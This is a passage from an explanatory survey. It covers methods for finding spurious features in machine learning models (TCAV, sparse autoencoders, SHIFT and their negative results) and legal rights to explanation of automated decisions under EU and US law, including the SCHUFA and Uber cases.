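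Defenders of testing can reply that the suspicion need not come from a person or a reliable source. DeGrave and colleagues got theirs from heatmaps, and Ravuru and Srivastava got theirs from a language model. If the source wrongly suggests that the model being tested uses a feature, intervening on that feature in enough examples should reveal the mistake.

Statistics can also identify candidate spurious features before anyone trains a model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, study programs that classify encrypted internet traffic, for instance by the app that sent it. They extract every field from the data packets and rank the fields by how much each reveals about the correct label. An expert then picks out the fields that have no meaningful connection to the task, such as timestamps, and the researchers mask or transform them to see how much a classifier's accuracy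 changes.

The argument that a shortcut must be associated with the label, and should therefore rank near the top, fails for features that work only in combination. Suppose two X-ray machines each scan 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and one tags only the sick patients while the other tags only the healthy ones. Neither the tag nor the machine predicts disease by itself, so both would rank at the bottom, but together they predict it perfectly.

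So the reply handles false suspicions better than missing ones. Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns must be expressible as a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style. They searched a six-part collection of chatbot answers for surface patterns that predicted which answer people preferred. One part yielded 95 candidate patterns, none of them significant. They could not tell whether that part had no such patterns or had some that their code could not express.

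## The case for examining internal representations

A feature that nobody can express in code or point to in an image may still have a simple form inside the model. For example, a network that relies on the sharpness of an X-ray must compute some quantity that varies with sharpness. Some researchers share Rudin's objection that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them, and argue that developers have to examine the signals in the network's layers.

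In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) argue for examining internal representations, using heatmaps of two cat photographs as an example. If the ears are brighter in one map than in the other, a developer can't tell how much ears matter to the network's recognition of cats in general, and can't use the maps to test ears in particular. Networks work with pixel values and internal signals, whereas people think in concepts such as "ear" or "striped", so Kim and colleagues looked for a way to translate between the two.

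### Testing for a named concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) lets a developer find out, for example, whether stripes influence a network's recognition of zebras.

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as 30 photographs of striped things from a search engine, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the signals in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of signals. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
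4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether moving the layer's signals slightly along v would raise the network's score for "zebra".
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

In symbols, step 4 calculates

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of signals that image x produces in the layer, h is the class score as a function of those signals, and ∇h is its gradient. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is greater than zero.

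Suppose a layer has one signal for the hospital tag and one for the lungs, and the concept vector for the tag is (1, 0). For one sick patient, the model's output for "sick" rises by 0.9 per unit of the first signal and by 0.2 per unit of the second. Then S = 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, which is positive, so this patient counts towards the tag's TCAV score. If S is positive for 97 of the 100 sick patients, the TCAV score is 0.97.

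Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different random comparison set each time. They accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, the accepted concepts included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The method doesn't require retraining the network, and it can test concepts that the network's developers didn't label.

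The TCAV score counts images and ignores the size of the effect, so a tag that raised the network's output by a trivial amount for every patient would get the maximum score of 1. The choice of examples can cause a worse error. Suppose the developer uses the first hospital's tagged X-rays as examples of "tag" and compares them with its untagged ones. Most of the tagged patients are sick and most of the untagged are healthy, so the linear classifier can separate the two sets partly by disease, and the vector might be (0.8, 0.6). A sound network that ignores the tag, with a gradient of (0, 1), would have S = 0.6 for every patient and a TCAV score of 1. Repeating the test with other untagged X-rays would give the same wrong answer. The developer could avoid the problem by pasting the tag onto copies of the untagged X-rays, because the two sets would then differ only in the tag.

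The developer also has to choose the right layer. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes earlier research in which a shortcut made of uniform noise emerged in a network's early layers and a localised one, such as a red square, in the later layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike TCAV, a *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of candidate features without being given any names.

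A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates the simpler approach of examining neurons one at a time. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, a hypothesis called *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activations, so every neuron takes part in many features.

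A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a layer's signals a as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

â = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Here b is a constant, each v is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current input. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the strengths to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

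The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the second penalty. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, used this technique to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

Suppose a layer has two signals and the list has three directions: (1, 0) for a hospital tag, (0, 1) for a cloudy lung and (0.6, 0.8) for a pacemaker. An X-ray produces the signals (3, 4). Three units of tag and four of cloudy lung reproduce them exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of pacemaker also reproduce them exactly, but the penalty is only 5λ, so the method chooses the pacemaker description. This will usually be correct if pacemakers are common and X-rays with both a tag and a cloudy lung are rare. But if an X-ray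 did show a tag and a cloudy lung in those proportions, the method would still report a pacemaker, and the explanation would omit the tag.

Someone still has to label the features, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. There may be too many features for people to label by hand, so *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. GPT-4o described one feature as covering ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

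The labels given to a model's internal features can be wrong because of a spurious correlation in the examples. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-scoring language model answers with 1,000 low-scoring ones. Some features seemed to mark good reasoning, but mostly tracked whether the answer contained a complete solution.

### Switching off gender in a biography classifier

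Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to repair a classifier whose training data contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation. They took only male professors and female nurses from a public collection of biographies, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the internal signals of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Neither a held-out test from the same filtered data nor worst-group accuracy could reveal the classifier's reliance on gender, because the data included no male nurses or female professors.

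Their method, SHIFT, first estimates how much the classifier's error would change if each autoencoder feature were set to zero. They calculated this with a variant of integrated gradients that averages the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. This identified 67 influential features. For each one, Marks and colleagues examined by hand the general web text that activated it and the words that became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

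They tested the results on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, agreement with gender is the share of predictions that match those of a classifier using only gender, so 50% means no reliance on gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
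| 55 neurons off, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data without using any biographies that broke the pattern. The classifier did better on its worst group when the researchers chose features by their own judgement of relevance than when features were chosen with the help of gender labels. The researchers had also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Crowdworkers also found features easier to interpret than neurons, rating the most influential features in the biography task 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and the most influential neurons 36.0.

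The experiment is weaker evidence that SHIFT can find a feature nobody suspects. Marks and colleagues say that the method doesn't require knowing the unintended signal in advance, but they built the gender correlation themselves before deciding which features were irrelevant. Gender is also easy to recognise in text. A cue such as the writing style of one source website might have been harder to distinguish from the way professors write. They also didn't compare SHIFT with simply deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, a natural first step for anyone who suspected gender.

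The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the signals, so a spurious feature in that remainder would not have appeared on the list of 67.

### The negative results

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes a measure called *spurious correlation removal* that automates much of SHIFT. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), the measure trains a classifier on data in which an attribute such as gender predicts the target, such as profession. It then zeroes the autoencoder features that encode the attribute and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. An autoencoder scores well if it has isolated the attribute in features that can be removed without impairing the classifier's ability to predict profession. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds that the standard version removes ten features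 and uses only two datasets.

The measure therefore tests how cleanly an autoencoder separates an attribute the experimenter has already named. It does not test discovery of the attribute, which was the main attraction of SHIFT. Small differences in score also don't mean much. *Aligned Training* reports that its method consistently beat standard training on one language model but did slightly worse on another when few features were active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that current benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to tell better designs from worse ones.

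Comparisons with simpler tools produced more damaging results for autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests that differed from the training examples. They expected a classifier restricted to a few readable autoencoder features to be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations. It did worse than a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained directly on the layer's signals. TCAV fits essentially the same kind of classifier in its third step. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

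In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether sparse autoencoders help identify spurious correlations. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. In a post on the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The paper also notes that SHIFT and comparable successes each examine a single example, with baselines of varying rigour.

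Readable features may not reflect anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and found that automated readability scores could not distinguish them from trained models. A network with random weights still responds differently to different inputs, so an autoencoder can find a direction that corresponds to legal documents, for example, even though the network has not learned to use that distinction. Similarly, a feature labelled "hospital tag" may show only that X-rays with tags look different from X-rays without them.

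The finding is a serious problem for any audit that only produces a list of labelled features. It is less serious for SHIFT, which covers only features that change the classifier's output and then confirms the repair on balanced data.

An autoencoder may also miss features that are present. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the signals. An autoencoder can therefore do well at reconstruction, which is what training rewards, without finding the right features.

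*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical trial prediction, offers some evidence on the other side. Its autoencoder features detected 58 of the attributes that experts had annotated, while random directions detected 19 and single neurons detected 5. The researchers also tested whether a feature's name matched its behaviour. In the task of predicting trial completion, 46% of the autoencoder features passed, compared with 20% of the random directions. On a harder version of the test, 25% and 4% passed. Training the autoencoder clearly helped, though most of its features still failed each version. The study randomised the directions and not the network itself, so it doesn't resolve the objection from Heap and colleagues.

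### Looking for features that nobody suspected

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) concedes that autoencoders may be worse than other tools when the concept is already known. It argues that the negative results come from such tasks, and that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has named, including spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes. The distinction is fair, since a linear probe can't be trained without labelled examples of the concept. But Kantamneni and colleagues' simple methods also did well at identifying spurious correlations, so the distinction doesn't explain all the negative results.

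One test of the argument is whether autoencoders have since exposed unsuspected faults in *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to produce better ones. These models can give higher scores to long, formatted or flattering answers than to correct ones. *IR³* (2026) breaks a reconstructed reward into a sum of autoencoder features, each with a fixed weight, which a person could in principle read like the terms of Caruana's additive model. *SteerRM* (2026) compares pairs of answers that differ in format to find features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features. But the researchers had chosen formatting as the target beforehand, and *BiasReducer* (2026) describes existing reward-model editing methods in general as correcting a bias that someone has specified in advance.

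*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to open-ended discovery. It applies sparse autoencoders to the human preference data from which reward models learn, without specifying hypotheses first. Across seven datasets, it found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the signal.

An autoencoder may not be necessary for this either. Ravuru and Srivastava searched their collection of chatbot answers with short lines of code and recovered several biases that other researchers had documented in reward models. In the part that tests safety, apologetic refusals were the strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 161. In another part, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting rather than particular words.

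For medical images, the evidence is very recent. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), nobody had previously identified the internal circuit that carries out a spurious correlation in a vision transformer (a common type of image network) used for medical images. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire made the most complete attempt to find and repair such a fault automatically in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

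Researchers trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The 1,152 training images came from 576 patients with a collapsed lung and a chest drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the underlying image network's activations into 12,288 features, and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated it most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and asked it to rate how spurious the feature was from 0 to 10. One version of the instructions named the chest drain as the problem. Even with the other version, which did not mention drains, Claude rated 38 features at 8 or higher, including drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image.

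Fel and colleagues used the flagged features to estimate which directions in the signals corresponded to spurious cues. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for sensitivity to those directions, much as right-reason ClArC does. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% before the repair. Several versions of the automatic repair raised it to at least 56.0%, the level an identical classifier reached when trained on balanced data.

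This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can find a spurious feature by examining a model's internal representations, but it does not show that they can do so without labels or hints. Drains were already a well-known shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The instructions that omitted drains still listed medical devices, image borders and printed text among the things to look for, and every example that Fel and colleagues give from that version belongs to one of those categories. They also used drain labels, which a developer who had never thought of drains would not have had, to assemble the balanced set of 600 X-rays from which they estimated the directions and to choose the settings of the repair.

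The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Even the target accuracy of 56.0% is barely better than chance, so the repaired classifier would be useless to a hospital.

The repair worked better when it penalised eight directions instead of one. Fel and colleagues suggest that this might be because drains vary in position and angle, or because the classifier was also using other cues, such as the image borders. They did not test these explanations separately, so it is unclear whether the classifier relied on any features that nobody had planted.

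## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

The law largely determines what rejected loan applicants can find out about the model, because it sets what the bank, or the company that supplied the credit score, must disclose. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

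### The articles and the recital

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

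Three other articles require organisations to provide information: Article 13 when an organisation collects data directly from a person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when a person asks what it is doing with their data. For decisions covered by Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. A bank whose loan decisions are covered must therefore give applicants this information when they fill in the form. After a refusal, an applicant can ask for it again under Article 15, and the bank normally has a month to answer.

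None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. The right to obtain an explanation of the decision reached appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, which lists it among the safeguards that people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

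In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation, because it requires that people be given information about the logic involved in automated decisions. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's input features relate to its predictions. A loan applicant could then learn which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority.

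Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the GDPR requires an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of why it reached a particular decision. On their reading, a bank could comply by listing the features in its model and describing how the model uses them. It would not have to tell an applicant why the model refused them.

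Wachter and colleagues argued that the notices under Articles 13 and 14 normally come before the decision, so they can't explain it. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which suggests that it also concerns future decisions. They also noted that the European Parliament had put a right to an explanation of the decision in the binding text, but the negotiators moved it to the recital. They cited a 2014 ruling under the previous law, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. They recommended adding a right to explanation to Article 22.

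Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the right follows from Articles 13 to 15, whatever it is called. They read "meaningful" as meaningful to the person concerned, who must learn enough to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and individual explanations can be separated. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands the system and knows what data it received can work out the reasons for a decision.

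In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that the debate over explanations focused on the wrong remedy. They accepted that some explanations could help people, especially those built around one person's case. But they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives individuals information that most of them lack the time, money or expertise to use. An individual explanation also can't show how a system treats a group. They put more hope in certification, outside scrutiny, and duties that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

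The first three positions differ on what the text means, which courts can settle. Edwards and Veale question whether the right would do any good, and a ruling on its scope cannot resolve that question.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

SCHUFA sells credit information to German banks, landlords and others. It calculates scores but doesn't grant or refuse loans, which raised the question of whether Article 22 applied to it.

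In case C-634/21 before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind their score. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner declined to act, and the applicant went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

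On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's clients give the score "a determining role" in granting credit (press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, CJEU, 2023). The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so SCHUFA needs to rely on one of the exceptions.

Without the ruling, SCHUFA could have answered that it decided nothing, and the bank could have answered that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. But the CJEU left national courts to establish whether a score had played a determining role in a decision. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, German courts disagreed on this question over the next two years. Customers rarely know how a bank reached its decision, so it mattered a great deal who had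 to prove the score's role.

### What the explanation must contain

In C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good.

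An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither providing meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. The customer then tried to enforce the decision, and the enforcement court asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the customer could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce a specific result, such as a credit profile. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable her to understand which of her data the company used. Under the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have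 changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

The judgment largely supports Selbst and Powles. The CJEU connected the information in Article 15 to the right to contest a decision, since a person who doesn't understand a decision can hardly challenge it. It also referred to the procedure applied to the customer's own data, whereas Wachter and colleagues had expected only a general description. But they were right that Article 22 has a narrow scope, so a customer who can't show that the decision was automated and significant still can't rely on this ruling.

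Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. Under Recital 63, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to a refusal of all information. The CJEU therefore held that a company that considers some of the required information secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports the same procedure. A national law can't exempt trade secrets as a rule, as an Austrian provision had done.

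Two German courts soon applied a similar reading to SCHUFA. A Bavarian court held in 2025 that a person can learn which data affected their score, how, and with what weight. General information about the method was not enough, according to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the state's legal database. In November, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had not adequately explained a score of 85.96% to a consumer whose loan application had failed. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court required the data protection authority to enforce a fuller explanation.

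### The four German judgments of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, returned to the subject on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters they received. Each contained the stored data and a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its clients over the previous twelve months. The table also gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit activity, the amount of credit in use and the length of credit history.

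Such a table doesn't show how much each rating counts toward the score. If it shows a high risk for recent credit activity and a low risk for everything else, a reader can't tell whether the recent activity greatly lowered the score or barely affected it. In October 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more, including information on the weighting of its main criteria.

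SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA, because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had played a determining role in any contract decision. Unless a score played that role, Article 22 doesn't apply, and neither does the duty to provide information about the logic. The Dresden court must now examine whether this happened for each claimant.

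But the court also made it much easier for claimants to prove. They need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, came at around the same time, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026). Rijo reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much from consumers.

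In its written reasons, the court also ruled against SCHUFA on secrecy. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another. It can't refuse merely by asserting that this would reveal its algorithm. The court didn't order SCHUFA to publish its formula, and SCHUFA can still argue that particular information is secret, but an authority or court would then have to assess that claim. The ruling is still a considerable change from 2014, when the same court allowed SCHUFA to withhold the weights.

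Press reports differ on what the court decided about the letters from 2023. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the court confirmed they were insufficient. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) is more careful, reporting that the letters would have been insufficient if the claimants have a right to the explanation, which the court in Dresden has yet to decide.

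The claimants had also asked about their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The court questioned whether the right covers this score. The doubt makes sense, since a bank can't base a decision on a score it never receives. The GDPR may therefore not require SCHUFA to explain the score that consumers are most likely to see.

*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* praises the new presumption but objects that the right to the weights comes too late. Someone who wants to check their score before applying for a flat does not yet have this right. They get it only after the landlord has chosen another tenant, when a correction may be of little use.

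A German amendment addresses this objection. Reuters reported that, from 20 November 2026, it would require SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not anyone had lost a contract because of the score. The four cases concern the earlier law, so the Dresden court must still decide them under the GDPR's narrower test.

Since 17 March 2026, SCHUFA has also offered a new score that consumers should find easier to follow, and it plans to retire the old one by the end of 2028. According to PwC Legal, the new score uses only 12 factors, including the age of the consumer's oldest credit card and the number of recent credit enquiries. Rudin recommends using simpler models for high-stakes decisions, since they leave a company with less to explain.

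### The Uber fine

Regulators can also enforce these rules even if no individual sues. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The case began when a French human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

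The authority found that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's statement, no human took part in these decisions, and blocked drivers lost their income from the platform. The authority concluded that Uber had broken Article 22. It also found a breach of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

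Uber disputes some of these facts. In Reuters's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025 according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the maximum is 4%.

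Uber has appealed. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the board of European data protection authorities on 8 October 2026, notes that no court has yet given a final decision. If Uber proves that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, those decisions might fall outside Article 22, depending largely on what the reviewers did. In a separate case in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human review at Uber was little more than symbolic.

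In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a 31-page draft, *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making*, which tries to specify what a good explanation looks like. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) says the draft covers, among other things, the content, timing and presentation of explanations. The draft also addresses the boundary between general and specific explanations, which Wachter and colleagues raised nearly a decade earlier. Many people may not know that they can ask for an explanation. PPC Land reports a survey by the authority in which almost two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

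The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a more specific right to an explanation. Companies such as Uber must explain decisions that an automated system makes or supports, and must give written reasons for suspending an account. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

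The GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply when a human makes a genuine decision with a model's help. Two newer EU laws cover many of these cases. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) provides a similar right for loans.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
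|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with such effects, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Covers a human decision that relies partly on a model | No, though a score with a determining role is itself a decision | Yes | Yes |
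| Content | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision |
| Who explains | Whoever makes the decision or the determining score | The organisation using the system | The lender |
| Start | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026 in the original act | 20 November 2026 |

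The credit directive requires an explanation in the widest range of cases. Applicants don't have to show that the score was decisive, or even that the lender refused them. They can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive avoids the main difficulty in the SCHUFA cases, although a lender that buys its scores must still find out enough about them to explain them. EU directives need national legislation to take effect, and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) records that member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass it. Germany published its law in May 2026.

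Article 86 covers more kinds of decision, including those about jobs, education, public benefits and credit, but not everything that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The right is limited to systems listed in Annex III, whereas most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, which the act covers separately. A patient sent home because of the tag model's output would therefore probably have no claim under Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so loan applicants will often have to use the credit directive instead.

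The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had designed this delay for the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties attached to them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is among those postponed. An organisation could plausibly argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027, and a court may have to resolve the question.

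In November 2025, as part of the same package, the Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. This change is not part of the law that took effect in July, and PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026, so the existing Article 22 governs the cases above. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. If legislators adopt the proposal, more organisations could lawfully automate their decisions. The duty to inform people about the logic of those decisions would become more important, because the prohibition would protect fewer people.

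### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

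The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for their low score, the lender must say so.

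But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For points-based scores, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. The two methods can give different answers, as in this invented example.

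| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 27 | 17 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 20 | 5 | 21 | 6 |

The first method ranks credit history first, and the second ranks income first. The choice of baseline affects integrated gradients in the same way. Both rankings describe the score accurately, but an applicant trying to improve their chances might act differently on each.

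The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In the first, from May 2022, the bureau said that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In the second, from September 2023, it warned lenders against simply picking the nearest reason from its sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably have to identify the behaviour, and "purchasing history" would be too vague.

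It is unclear whether the bureau still endorses either circular. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue less guidance in future. The circulars only interpreted the statute and Regulation B, so lenders' duties don't depend on them. A lender that can't give specific and accurate reasons would still be breaking the regulation, although the bureau may now be less likely to act against it.

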